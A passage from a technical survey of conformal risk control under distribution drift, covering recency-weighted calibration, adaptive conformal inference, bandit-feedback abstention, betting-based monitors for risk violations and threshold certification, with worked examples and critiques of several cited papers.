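If ε is 0.0001, the excess is at most 2 percentage points with weights of 0.99 and at most 10 points with 1,000 equally weighted cases. If ε is 0.001, the bound with weights of 0.99 rises to 20 points, although the actual excess may be much smaller.

A strict risk target can't be met if older observations lose weight too quickly. If each observation's weight is 0.99 times that of the next newer one, the weights in any finite record add up to less than 100. The allowance for the unseen next case is one divided by that sum, so it alone exceeds a target of 1%. The system would then always abstain, even if its model had never made a mistake.

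After an abrupt change, the bound is useless at first and then improves. If the change happened *k* steps ago, Barber and colleagues bound the loss of coverage by 0.99^*k*, which is 10 percentage points after 230 steps and 1 point after 460. With 1,000 equally weighted cases, 230 of them from after the change, the bound would be 77 points.

Farinhas and colleagues derive exponential weights from a trade-off between the extra term in the bound and the concentration of weight on a few cases. For steady drift, the best compromise is a weight that shrinks by a constant factor with each step back in time. The designer must still choose that factor, because ε is unknown and the trade-off does not settle how much concentration to accept.

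### Tests on simulated series and electricity data

In their 2023 experiments, Farinhas and colleagues used simulated series of 2,000 points, in which a model predicted which of ten labels applied to each point. The loss was the share of true labels that the prediction set missed, and the target was 20%. In one version the relation between inputs and labels changed abruptly at steps 500 and 1,500, and in another it drifted steadily. They recalibrated at every step after the first 200 and averaged the results over ten runs.

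| Series | Risk with ordinary rule | Risk with weights of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws, no change | 19.1% | 18.1% |
| Two abrupt changes | 24.6% | 19.6% |
| Steady drift | 22.5% | 18.2% |

The weighted rule was about one point more cautious even without any change, probably because it makes a larger allowance for the new case. The remaining three to four points of improvement came from adapting to the change. The risk averaged 19.6% but was not always below 20%. It rose after each abrupt change, and the weighted rule brought it back to the target sooner.

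The researchers also predicted the transfer of electricity between two Australian states from prices and demand, using 3,444 readings taken between 9 a.m. and noon. Transfers ranged from 0 to 1, the loss was the distance by which the true value fell outside the predicted interval, and the target was an average loss of 0.05. The readings were noisier in the middle of the period, where the ordinary rule produced intervals that were too narrow and its loss exceeded the target. The weighted rule kept the loss close to 0.05. When the researchers shuffled the readings, which makes them exchangeable, all methods performed similarly.

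Giving recent data more weight in model fitting as well as calibration produced narrower intervals on the electricity data. Barber and colleagues measured this effect in a simulation with two abrupt changes and a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 83.5% of outcomes with an average interval width of 5.99. Weighting only the calibration raised coverage to 88.4% but widened the intervals to 6.83. Weighting the model fit too gave 90.6% coverage and a width of 4.13. The intervals narrowed because a model fitted mainly to recent data makes smaller errors, while weighting only the calibration gives a more accurate measure of an outdated model's errors without reducing them.

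Stocker and colleagues report that, after a jump in the mean of a simulated series, coverage stayed near the 90% target with weights of 0.99, but fell to about 84% with ordinary calibration and 81% with a window of the last 50 calibration cases. This result is harder to explain, because they describe all 300 calibration cases as coming before the jump. Reweighting those earlier errors cannot show how large the errors will be after the jump, so something other than the weights must have kept coverage near the target.

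### Weighting by similarity as well as age

The most recent cases are not always the most relevant. Farinhas and colleagues tried weighting each calibration question by its similarity in meaning to the new question. On Natural Questions, with a 30% risk target, this reduced the average set from 24.6 answers to 23.0 at the same risk. They split the questions at random, so the experiment tested efficiency and not robustness to drift. These weights depend on the new input, so the theorem does not cover them. The bound must then use total variation distances conditional on the weights, which are harder to limit.

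Schmitt (2026), in *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets*, aims to set a daily limit that a portfolio's loss exceeds on only 1% of days (the 99% value-at-risk). Such limits tend to fail during crises, when losses are largest. The method adds a safety buffer to an existing forecast, calculated from past forecast errors. Errors count more if they are recent and if market volatility at the time was similar to today's. When the effective sample size gets too small, the method weights errors by age alone.

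Schmitt tested the method on a US stock index and sixteen portfolios from 2018 to 2024. The table shows results for a slow forecaster that uses the previous 500 days. "Stress days" are the 20% of days with the highest recent volatility, about 350 days. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) adjusts its error level after each outcome.

| Calibration | Index: stress days over the limit | Portfolios: share of stress days over the limit | Portfolios: average limit |
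|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, recent window | 11 | 2.36% | 4.92% |
| ACI | 8 | 1.64% | 5.21% |
| Age | 4 | 1.21% | 5.54% |
| Age and similarity | 3 | 0.82% | 6.27% |

Using similarity as well as age prevented only one breach on the index. The portfolios provide more evidence, but they all hold US shares over the same seven years, so they are far from sixteen independent tests. The gain also came with a higher limit, which requires a bank to hold more capital. With a forecaster that already tracked volatility, using similarity did not change the number of breaches on the index's stress days but raised the average limit from 3.25% to 3.81%.

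Schmitt's theorem assumes that forecast errors are independent given the sequence of market conditions, and it bounds the loss of coverage given that sequence. The theorem is false as stated when the weights of past errors add up to less than 99, because a valid 99% limit would then have to be infinite, but the method uses the largest past error. For example, with ten equally weighted, exchangeable errors, a new error would exceed the largest of them one time in eleven.

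### Abstaining from part of a forecast

A forecast often covers several future steps, and a model may be reliable for only some of them. Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horion Time series Forecasting*, study three ways to abstain. The system may reject the whole forecast, drop the final steps, or forecast only an unbroken interval of steps. In each case, they look for the rule that minimizes selective risk (here, the expected loss per forecast step) while still forecasting a required share of steps on average.

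The best rule for rejecting whole forecasts adds up the expected losses of all steps and abstains when the total is above a cut-off. The other two rules subtract a fixed reward γ from the expected loss of each forecast step and choose the steps with the lowest total. Suppose γ is 5 and the expected losses over four days are 8, 3, 2 and 6. A system that can only cut off the tail should forecast days one to three, for a total of 13 − 15 = −2, because it has to include the poor first day to reach the two good ones. A system that can choose any interval should forecast only days two and three, for a total of 5 − 10 = −5.

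The researchers trained a small neural network to predict both the series and its own squared error, and tested it on 24 datasets with horizons of 6 to 50 steps and required answer rates from 70% to 95%. When rejecting whole forecasts, their method had a lower selective risk than three earlier uncertainty measures on 22 of the datasets, by 14% to 19% on average. Cutting off only the tail of a forecast lowered the risk by another 7%, and choosing which interval to keep lowered it by a further 2%. The last gain was small because uncertainty usually grows with time, so the best interval usually starts at the first step. The gain was larger on datasets where the best interval started later.

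These results are measured and do not guarantee a level of risk. The formal constraint is on the answer rate, and the systems that rejected whole forecasts consistently came within 5 percentage points of the required rate. Stradiotti and colleagues set the cut-off or γ using only the inputs of the calibration series, not the outcomes, so calibration cannot detect that the model's error estimates are too low. They also assume that whole series, such as the records of different patients, are exchangeable. Steps within a series may depend on each other, but the method does not address drift from one series to the next.

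Conformal risk control could add a guarantee for the version that cuts off the tail. The loss would be the total over accepted steps, divided by the full horizon and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This loss is monotone in γ because lowering γ can only shorten the forecast. If the series are exchangeable, the ordinary rule would keep the marginal expected loss within its target. The loss is not monotone for the interval version, because a small change in γ can move the forecast to a different part of the horizon.

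### Selective risk under drift

None of these weighted methods is yet guaranteed to control selective risk under drift of an unknown form. In June 2026, Yu and Liu noted that the existing weighted and non-exchangeable versions of conformal risk control do not cover selective risk, and left this to future work. The weighted version of SCoRE by Bai and Jin comes close, but it controls batch deployment risk and requires pure covariate shift. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) gives a weighted bound that holds with high probability under drift, but the bound applies to the risk of an AI agent's whole sequences of actions.

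A guarantee for a fixed threshold is possible in principle if the cases are independent and the designer can put an upper limit on the drift. The designer could test whether the expected value of *A*(*L* − α) is at most zero, where *A* is again the decision to answer, as in Yu and Liu's certificate. With weights of 0.99, Hoeffding's inequality requires a margin of 7.6 percentage points for 90% confidence, and drift of 0.0001 per step adds another point. At a 10% target, a system that made no errors would then have to answer at least 86% of inputs to pass. A bound that uses the variance of the losses could reduce the margin, but with an effective sample of 199, a system that abstains often would still find it hard to pass.

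Other approaches replace weighting with stronger assumptions or new labels. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a system for language-model decisions, certifies a separate threshold for each known set of conditions, using the Clopper–Pearson bound and the stop-at-first-failure scan. The limit on selective risk holds with 90% confidence if the calibration and deployment data within each set are independent draws from the same distribution. For unseen conditions, the paper offers no guarantee and reports only how often the system exceeded its target.

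In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) instead label a random sample from a window of the most recent inputs (1,024 in their experiments). They derive an upper bound on the selective risk within that window and show that, with high probability, the bound holds at all times simultaneously. Random sampling makes the bound valid however the series has drifted, but the bound covers only inputs that have already arrived, and the next input may come from a different distribution.

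## Can feedback after each decision keep the long-run risk at its target?

Recency weights depend on a guess about how fast the data drift. A system that learns the outcome of each decision before making the next can avoid that guess by becoming more cautious after an error and slightly less cautious after a success. Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced this approach for prediction sets in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* and called it adaptive conformal inference (ACI).

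### A threshold that responds to errors

The original method adjusts the error level used to build each set. A simpler version, which Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse, adjusts the threshold directly. Each candidate label has a score between 0 and 1 for how badly it fits the input, and the set in round *t* contains every label that scores at most λₜ. Write *e*ₜ = 1 if the set misses the true label and 0 otherwise. The next threshold is

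λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + γ(*e*ₜ − α),

where γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success lowers it by 0.005, so one miss in ten rounds leaves it where it started.

The threshold can't wander far. Above 1, the set contains every label, so it cannot miss and the threshold falls. Below 0, the set is empty, so it always misses and the threshold rises. The threshold therefore stays within an interval of length 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over *T* rounds gives

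λ_(T+1) − λ₁ = γ · (number of misses − α*T*).

The left-hand side is at most 1 + γ in absolute value, so the number of misses differs from α*T* by at most (1 + γ)/γ. With a step size of γ = 0.05, this bound is 21 misses, so the miss rate is within 0.021 of the target after 1,000 rounds and within 0.0021 after 10,000.

This argument uses no probability, so it holds for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an adversary. The bound always holds, and it applies to the misses that actually occur rather than to an average over calibration draws. But it limits only their average over many rounds.

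A larger step tightens the bound but makes the sets change size more from round to round. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 to predict stock-market volatility with a 10% target. Their bound then allows the error rate to miss the target by 18 percentage points after 1,000 rounds, and it takes about 9,000 trading days, or 36 years, to reduce that to 2 points. ACI did much better in practice than the bound guarantees. On the four stocks they show, coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range expected if errors were independent and occurred 10% of the time. A fixed error level sometimes failed badly, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Gibbs and Candès chose these four stocks from twelve because the fixed level clearly failed on them, but they report that ACI performed well on all twelve.

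### Beyond right-or-wrong losses

In *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022) replace *e*ₜ with any bounded loss. If the loss is below the target at the most cautious setting and above it at the least cautious one, the average loss converges to the target on any sequence. If only the first condition holds, the average loss is at most the target plus a constant divided by *T*. A system that can abstain always meets the first condition.

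Unlike conformal risk control, this method works even if more caution sometimes raises the loss. The proof depends only on what happens at the extremes, where the threshold has to reverse direction. Users can also retrain the model after every round, since the proof holds for any sequence of models.

The method can also control several losses at once. In one experiment, Feldman and colleagues predicted an interval for the distance to the object at each pixel of a driving video, aiming to cover 80% of pixels. Average coverage was 80.00%, but in 17% of frames the intervals covered less than 60% of the pixels at the centre of the image. The researchers then added a second loss for such frames, with a 10% target and its own adjustable parameter. The share of these frames fell to 9.9%, while overall coverage rose to about 85.6% because the intervals widened.

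### What the average says about a single round

A guarantee on the long-run average does not apply to any particular round. For example, a rule that returns every label for nine rounds and an empty set on the tenth has a miss rate of exactly 10% without using the data. ACI normally behaves far more sensibly, but its bound alone does not rule out sets that alternate between too wide and too narrow.

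Errors can also cluster. With a 10% target and a step of 0.05, up to 23 misses in a row can occur before the threshold is high enough to include every label. Feldman and colleagues measured clustering with a counter that rises by one with each consecutive miss and returns to zero after a success. For independent errors at a 10% rate, the counter averages 1/9. On five real series, including traffic, wind power and electricity prices, controlling the miss rate alone left the average above 1/9. When they used the counter as the loss, both the counter and coverage met their targets.

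### What the long-run guarantee costs on stable data

A threshold with a constant step never settles, even if the data are independent draws from one distribution. With the numbers above, it moves by at least 0.005 each round, so the probability of a miss keeps fluctuating. Under split conformal prediction, that probability approaches the target on such data, but after the distribution shifts, misses may be too frequent for a long time.

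In November 2026, Gui and colleagues determined how much of this fluctuation is unavoidable. They require the miss rate to be within κ*T*^(−β) of the target after any number of rounds *T*, whatever the data, where κ is a constant and a larger β makes the limit stricter. They then compare the method, on independent draws, with an ideal one that knows the distribution and misses with probability exactly α. They measure the difference between the two methods by the expected number of rounds on which only one of them misses.

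For split conformal prediction, this quantity grows like √*T*. No method can do better on every distribution, because any method has to learn the right threshold from data. Adding a long-run limit doesn't change that rate for β up to 1/2, but for larger β the best possible rate is *T*^β.

The change occurs at β = 1/2 because of chance variation. Even the ideal method's misses behave like tosses of a biased coin, so the number of misses over 10,000 rounds with a 10% target has a standard deviation of 30. This standard deviation grows like √*T*, while the limit allows the number of misses to deviate by κ*T*^(1−β). The allowance grows faster than √*T* when β is below 1/2, so the ideal method soon stops reaching the limit. When β is above 1/2, the allowance grows more slowly, and even a perfectly calibrated method must keep changing its sets to stay within it.

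The method that achieves the best rate returns the split conformal prediction set unless the round's outcome could push the running total past a limit. If a miss would push the total above the upper limit, the method returns every label instead. If a success would push the total below the lower limit, it returns an empty set. The underlying conformal method continues to learn from every observation, including those from rounds in which its set is replaced.

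ACI can satisfy the same limits if its steps shrink in proportion to *t*^(−(1−β)), but its cost grows faster. The table uses κ = 2.

| β | Deviation allowed after 10,000 rounds | Cost with overrides | Cost with ACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,262 misses | *T*^0.5 | *T*^0.65 |
| 0.5 | 200 misses | *T*^0.5 | *T*^0.75 |
| 0.7 | 32 misses | *T*^0.7 | *T*^0.85 |

In 500 simulated series of 250,000 rounds, both methods followed these rates.

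The override method is optimal for stable data, but its sets can be uninformative after a shift. If its ordinary sets started to miss the true label 30% of the time, it would have to return every label on about two thirds of rounds to bring the average miss rate back to 10%, until its calibration data reflected the shift. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the sets informative under drift.

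They also consider different limits for too many and too few misses, and find that the looser limit determines the cost. A user who only wants to prevent too many errors can therefore set a very strict upper limit without changing the √*T* rate. An abstaining system could limit its marginal risk with the same kind of override, refusing an input whenever an error would push the running total over the limit.

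### The wrong risk and the missing labels

If abstentions count as zero loss, the update needs no labels for refused inputs. But it then holds only the marginal risk at α, so the selective risk is α divided by the answer rate. With a 10% target, a system that answers a quarter of its inputs could get 40% of its answers wrong without the update correcting it.

Counting each abstention as a loss of α, as Angelopoulos did for a fixed calibration set, changes the update to

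λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + γ*A*ₜ(*L*ₜ − α),

where the system answers if its confidence is at least λₜ. The threshold now moves only after an answer. If confidence lies between 0 and 1, the threshold still cannot rise above 1 + γ, so summing the updates shows that the selective risk over *N* answers is at most α + (1 + γ)/(γ*N*). With a step of 0.05, the excess is at most 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 answers, on any sequence.

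A system that receives feedback only when it answers may stop answering forever. If the threshold starts at 0.5, twelve confident wrong answers in a row push it above 1. The system then refuses every input, so it receives no more feedback and never lowers the threshold. To recover, it must occasionally answer an input that it would otherwise refuse.

Kotte argues that missing labels make strict control impossible. The theorem is that if a system learns outcomes only when it answers, an adversary can force any procedure that ever answers to exceed the target at some point. In the proof, the adversary makes the first answer wrong, which brings the selective risk so far to 100%. The same proof applies to a system that sees every outcome, because it too must answer before learning whether it is right. The theorem therefore shows that any guarantee must allow some excess early on, but it does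 not show that missing labels are the cause.

### Learning from reactions to the answers given

Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, study a system whose only feedback is a user's reaction to the answers it gives, such as a thumbs up or down. This is called bandit feedback, after a gambler who sees only the payout of the slot machine just played. An adversary may choose the questions based on the system's past decisions.

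The ExAUL method chooses among 1,000 fixed thresholds. The loss in each round combines a penalty of 1 for abstaining with a risk term, which is the error if the system answers and α if it abstains. The risk term gets √*T* times as much weight as the penalty. Regret is the system's total loss minus that of the best single threshold in hindsight.

A limit on regret also limits the selective risk, because one of the available thresholds always abstains. The system's total loss can therefore exceed the loss from permanent abstention by at most the regret. Writing *N* for the number of answers and *w* for the weight on the risk term, this rearranges to

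wrong answers − α*N* ≤ (*N* + (1 + *w*) · regret) / *w*.

With *w* = √*T* and regret of order √*T*, the right-hand side is also of order √*T*. Dividing by *N* shows that any excess in selective risk shrinks over time, as long as the answer rate does not fall towards zero.

To keep regret low, ExAUL uses each reaction to evaluate many thresholds. If the system answers with a confidence of 0.7 and gets a thumbs down, every threshold up to 0.7 would have led to the same error. If it abstains, it doesn't find out whether the answer was right, and learns only the loss of the other thresholds that would have abstained. ExAUL draws a threshold at random each round, favouring those with low estimated losses, and divides each observed loss by slightly more than the probability of observing it, so that rarely seen outcomes count for more. Sharing feedback across thresholds gives regret of order √(*T*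 ln *H*) for *H* thresholds, the same order as if the system saw every outcome. Without sharing, the bound would be about √*H* times larger, or 32 times for 1,000 thresholds.

The guarantee is nevertheless loose. After 30,000 rounds with 1,000 thresholds, a system that answers half of its inputs is guaranteed, with 90% confidence, a selective risk within about 14 percentage points of the target. Reducing the margin to one point would take about six million rounds. The simple update on answered rounds guarantees that the risk exceeds the target by at most 0.14 points after the same 15,000 answers, but a system that uses it cannot start answering again once it stops.

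ExAUL does not guarantee a useful answer rate either, because its loss gives abstention so little weight. Over 30,000 rounds, a system that never answers has a total loss at most 172 higher than that of a threshold whose selective risk is exactly α. The regret bound allows a gap of about 2,000, so it does not rule out a system that never answers, and evidence that the method keeps answering has to come from experiments.

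Lee and colleagues tested it on questions from TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions, with a smaller language model standing in for the user. The smaller model's judgements matched human labels on 92% of about 4,300 responses. The table gives the selective risk after 60,000 rounds with a 10% target. "Mixed" means the two kinds of question arrived in random order, and "in sequence" means all the TriviaQA questions came first.

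| Share from Natural Questions | GPT-5.4, mixed | GPT-5.4, in sequence | Llama-3.1-8B, mixed | Llama-3.1-8B, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 8.2% | 8.4% |
| 40% | 8.7% | 8.3% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| 60% | 10.5% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| 80% | 13.8% | 11.1% | 13.0% | 12.4% |

The risk exceeded the target in most streams where hard questions were the majority. It also differed between datasets, at about 16–21% on Natural Questions and 5–7% on TriviaQA whatever the mix, because the guarantee covers only the stream as a whole.

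In a simulated conversation of 15,000 questions, the selective risk fell to about 11% with a 10% target, compared with 19% for a system that always answered. In another test, an adversary that saw the system's past decisions began by asking only hard questions, which made the system abstain more. It then asked a mix of questions the model got wrong with high confidence and questions it got right with low confidence. The selective risk still stayed below its 20% target.

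### Sixteen transfers between datasets

Kotte tested ACI under a larger change by calibrating on one dataset and deploying on another. The data changed from news to social media or Wikipedia for finding names, and from trivia questions to search-engine questions for question answering. This gave 16 combinations of model and datasets, each with a 10% target for selective risk. At each of seven step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1, 14 of the 16 runs exceeded the target. A fixed threshold also failed on 14. The few runs that met the target abstained on almost everything.

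Kotte attributes the failures to the difficulty of the new data, where the models erred on 40% to 84% of inputs. But a method can still meet its risk target at such error rates by abstaining more, here on at least 33% to 82% of inputs.

The choice of risk explains more, because the update controls the marginal risk while Kotte counts violations of the selective risk. Kotte acknowledges that the selective risk settles at about α divided by the answer rate. Even with a perfect score, a system with a 40% error rate must refuse 30% of inputs to reach a marginal risk of 10%, which leaves a selective risk of 14%. With an 84% error rate, the selective risk would be at least 38%. A correct implementation of ACI would therefore be expected to miss the selective target on all 16 transfers, unless it stopped answering.

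The printed update also has the wrong sign. The system answers when its confidence is at least λ, but the update is

λₜ = λₜ₋₁ + γ(α − loss).

A wrong answer therefore lowers the threshold and makes further answers more likely, while an abstention raises it and makes further abstentions more likely. A rule like this tends to push a system towards answering everything or nothing.

The reported results fit this pattern. With a step of 0.01, eight of the 16 runs answered at least 90% of inputs, and their selective risk was within 2 percentage points of the model's ordinary error rate. Another four abstained on more than 90% of inputs.

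The wrong sign seems to have been in the code as well as in the text, and the results at the largest step size, 0.1, are stronger evidence of this. At that step size, a correctly signed update would keep the marginal risk within about one percentage point of the target over 1,287 inputs, the size of the smallest deployment dataset. Kotte reports average abstention of 26% at this step size, and the models' error rates averaged 57%. Abstaining on 26% of inputs can lower the marginal risk by at most 26 points, so the average marginal risk must have been at least 31%, three times the target.

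One other possible explanation is that many outputs shared the highest score. Kotte keeps the threshold within the range of the scores, so even with a correct update, the threshold could then get stuck at the top. For this to explain the eight runs that answered nearly everything, at least 90% of outputs in each run would have had to share that score.

The choice of risk is therefore enough to explain why so many runs failed, and the sign of the update explains why they missed the target by so much, with selective risks as high as 79%. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a correct update could control selective risk after such a change. Kotte also reports that ACI reduced violations from 15 of 25 configurations to one under gradual change. A reversed update could also produce that result if most systems stopped answering, since a system that always abstains meets the target.

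A separate monitor that received every outcome had no violations on the 16 transfers. ACI itself would bound selective risk if the sign were corrected and each abstention counted as a loss of α. With a step of 0.01, selective risk would exceed 10% by at most 101 divided by the number of answers, although the system might soon stop answering on data this hard.

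## How can a deployed system detect that its guarantee no longer holds?

A clinic that calibrated its threshold last year may want to keep it until the risk rises above the target, and to find out quickly when that happens. For this it needs an alarm with a known rate of false alarms. Adaptive conformal inference does not provide one, because it adjusts the threshold after every outcome without testing whether the risk has exceeded the target.

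### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

If a system repeatedly checks recent outcomes with an ordinary confidence bound, false alarms become likely. Suppose the true error rate is exactly at its 10% limit, and each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the checks use separate outcomes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%.

Pooling all outcomes since deployment makes the checks overlap, so false alarms accumulate more slowly, but one is still certain eventually. After *n* outcomes, the margin of an ordinary bound is proportional to 1/√*n*. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the measured error rate repeatedly deviates from its true value by an amount of order √(log log *n* / *n*). These deviations are slightly larger than the margin, so one eventually crosses it.

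### Betting that the system is failing

A valid alarm can use the gambler from the test of selective risk, with the bet reversed. The gambler now bets that losses will exceed the target. Wealth starts at 1, and a loss of *L* multiplies it by

1 + κ(*L* − α),

where the gambler fixes the bet κ before seeing the outcome. The alarm sounds when wealth reaches 1/δ. If the expected loss given the past never exceeds α, wealth is never expected to grow, so by Ville's inequality the chance of a false alarm is at most δ however long the clinic watches.

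With a target of 10% and a constant bet of 2, each wrong answer multiplies wealth by 2.8 and each correct one by 0.8. With δ at 0.1, the alarm sounds when wealth reaches 10.

| Answer | Outcome | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.80 |
| 2 | wrong | 2.24 |
| 3 | correct | 1.79 |
| 4 | correct | 1.43 |
| 5 | wrong | 4.01 |
| 6 | correct | 3.21 |
| 7 | wrong | 8.99 |
| 8 | correct | 7.19 |
| 9 | wrong | 20.14 |

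The alarm sounds at the ninth answer, after four errors. At an error rate of 30%, the alarm typically takes about 15 answers to sound. At 15%, a bet of 2 is too large and wealth tends to shrink. The best constant bet for that rate is 0.56, which takes about 190 answers to trigger the alarm.

A constant bet also loses money while the system works well. After 100 answers with a 5% error rate, a gambler who bets 2 has about a ten-millionth of the original wealth. If the error rate then jumps to 30%, the alarm takes about 120 answers to sound, instead of the 15 it would take starting from the original wealth.

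### A monitor for unknown shifts

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to data that may shift in any way and depend on the past. The method assumes only that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that the true label arrives after each decision. The bet grows as the average past loss rises further above the target. It is zero when the average is within the target, so the gambler loses no money during those periods.

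A long history of low losses still slows detection, because it keeps the average loss low after a change. Timans and colleagues therefore suggest using only a sliding window of recent outcomes. The false-alarm guarantee still holds if the window affects only the size of the bet. If the window also removes old outcomes from the wealth, each step in effect starts a new betting game, and Ville's inequality doesn't bound the chance of a false alarm across all those games together.

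The researchers tested the monitor with α and δ both at 10%. In one experiment, they gradually mixed pictures of house numbers into a stream of ordinary photographs, and the model had to flag the house numbers. In another, a model trained on 11 years of satellite images labelled land use in the following five years. An alarm based on the plain running average reacted quickly but raised too many false alarms. The betting monitor kept false alarms under control, and on the satellite images it had the shortest delays of the methods that did so.

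Timans and colleagues run one such test for each candidate threshold and discard a threshold when its test raises an alarm. The false-alarm guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so the chance of at least one false alarm among many safe thresholds can be well above δ. A threshold that has not been discarded may still be unsafe, because the test may have had too few outcomes to detect the problem.

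For an abstaining system, the gambler can bet only on answered inputs, multiplying wealth by 1 + κ*A*(*L* − α), where *A* is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. The alarm then tests whether the selective risk has exceeded α and needs no labels for inputs on which the system abstains.

### Why repair takes more evidence than detection

An alarm is evidence that the risk exceeded the target at some point. It does not identify a threshold that would be safe now, and Timans and colleagues leave that problem to later work.

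To restore the guarantee, the designer must show that some threshold is safe under the new conditions, which usually takes more data than detecting the failure. In the example, detecting a 30% error rate takes about 15 answers. Certifying a new threshold at which 5% of answers are wrong takes about 80, using the Clopper–Pearson bound with a 10% target and 90% confidence. If that threshold accepts a quarter of inputs, the designer needs about 320 inputs collected after the change.

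The labels needed also depend on whether the new threshold is stricter or looser than the old one. A stricter threshold accepts only inputs that the old one would have accepted, so labels for those inputs are enough to test it. A looser threshold would also accept some inputs that the system now refuses, so testing it requires labels for some of those.

### Recalibrating as data accumulate

Suppose the clinic keeps adding labelled cases to its calibration set and recalculates the threshold each time. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* keeps the risk at or below α at every sample size simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ, whereas an ordinary high-probability guarantee covers one sample size chosen in advance. The method chooses the least cautious threshold whose average calibration loss is at most α minus a margin.

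The margin shrinks like √(log log *n* / *n*), in line with the excursions described above. The paper proves that, for prediction sets and under mild conditions, any fixed schedule of margins that shrinks faster is certain to produce a miss rate above the target at some sample size.

For a target of 10% and δ = 0.1, the formulas in the paper give the following margins, in percentage points.

| Calibration cases | Average guarantee | High probability at one sample size | High probability at every sample size |
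|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

With fewer than 53 cases, the anytime-valid margin exceeds the target, so an abstaining system would refuse every input. The method requires a monotone loss and therefore controls the marginal risk.

It also assumes independent draws from one distribution, so it allows repeated recalibration but does not detect drift. The version for distribution shift works only if the designer knows the weights exactly, and its margin depends on the sum of the squared weights. In the earlier example of printed and handwritten forms, the margin with 10,000 cases rises from 1.2 points to at least 4.0 if the sample has the expected mix.

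### Answering only after certification

A system can also start by refusing everything and relax its threshold as evidence arrives. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) presents such a method for small language models that an organisation runs itself and keeps training on its own cases. An automatic checker passes or fails each output, for example by comparing a drug dose with clinical rules.

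The method makes the original bet, that losses stay below α, separately for each of 15 thresholds and tracks the wealth from each bet. It uses the loosest threshold whose wealth has grown large enough to certify it. With δ = 0.1, the required wealth is 300, because the method reserves half of δ for another part of the proof and divides the rest among the thresholds.

Khosravi and Huo prove that the time to certification scales as well as possible with the gap between the true risk and the target, but their betting rule can still be slow. If the target is 10% and a threshold's outputs fail 5% of the time, the best constant bet brings an account to 300 after about 340 outputs. Their rule would bet about a ninth as much and need about 1,900 outputs. They shorten the wait by starting the accounts on calibration data.

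For the threshold to loosen, the checker must also examine withheld outputs, because these provide the evidence for looser thresholds. The guarantee still holds if it checks only released outputs. Checking a random fraction of all outputs also works, but certification takes proportionally longer.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the share of failures among released outputs stays below α plus a term of order 1/√*N* at all times, where *N* is the number of outputs released so far. The proof assumes that looser thresholds are riskier and that a safe threshold does not become unsafe later. The second assumption rules out the event that an alarm is meant to detect. In the basic version, a threshold's certificate never expires, so the system would keep using the threshold after the model had deteriorated.

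A second version cancels all certificates at scheduled times. Khosravi and Huo suggest restarting every 1,000 to 2,000 rounds under moderate shift and estimate that recertification takes 100 to 400 rounds after each restart. Between restarts, the limit of safety may still fall by no more than one step on the list of thresholds. A betting alarm run alongside the certificates could cancel them sooner.

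In the experiments, the failure rate never exceeded the target on 480 streams from eight question sets. It also stayed within the target in 100 runs across five settings where the models continued to train, and the system answered at least half of the inputs in each setting. These runs are weak evidence about drift because the researchers lengthened the streams by replaying the data in shuffled order.

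On 16 deliberately difficult orderings of the questions, the method again had no violations, but on nine of them it never answered. This contradicts the paper's claim that the method kept answering in every setting.

Kotte's monitor works in a similar way. It had no violations on the 16 transfers between datasets because it certified none of them and abstained. On easier streams, it answered 65% to 97% of inputs. These streams were JSON extraction, where the target was 10% and the models' average risk was 3%, and finding names in news, where the target was 40% and the average risk was 36%. A system that answered everything would usually have met those targets, so the experiment shows how many answers are withheld while waiting for a certificate more than it shows an ability to separate safe inputs from risky ones.

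The monitor needs outcomes for both accepted and refused inputs. Kotte describes the monitor's guarantee as valid under arbitrary shift, but the previous section's adversary, who makes the first answer wrong, can defeat this guarantee too.

### Checking a random sample of recent inputs

Labelling every input is often too expensive. The controller of Lamaakal and colleagues labels a random sample of the last 1,024 inputs, using at most 3,000 labels for the whole stream. It bounds the selective risk in the window by dividing an upper bound on the marginal risk by the larger of two values: a lower bound on the answer rate and a required minimum answer rate. Labels that staff request for suspicious cases can help with diagnosis, but they would bias the certificate.

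If the bound is above the target, the check fails, and the controller refers selected cases to a human and schedules either retraining or a return to an earlier model. On tissue images from several hospitals, risk never exceeded the 20% target with the full controller, but it did so for seven time steps without the certificate and for 46 with a system that only raised alarms. When the budget was cut to 1,000 labels, there were two violations and recovery took 86 steps instead of 62.

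These results do not fit the published formula. The controller requests at most 64 labels per step. Even if all 64 answers are correct, the formula gives an upper bound of 31% at the first step and 45% by step 1,000, because it divides δ among all time steps. The certificate could therefore never have met the 20% target. The controller also could not have referred every case to humans, because at the stated cost of 0.3 units per step, it would have exceeded the reported total of 24.6 units after 82 steps. The experiments seem to have used a different margin, so they provide little evidence about the certificate as published.

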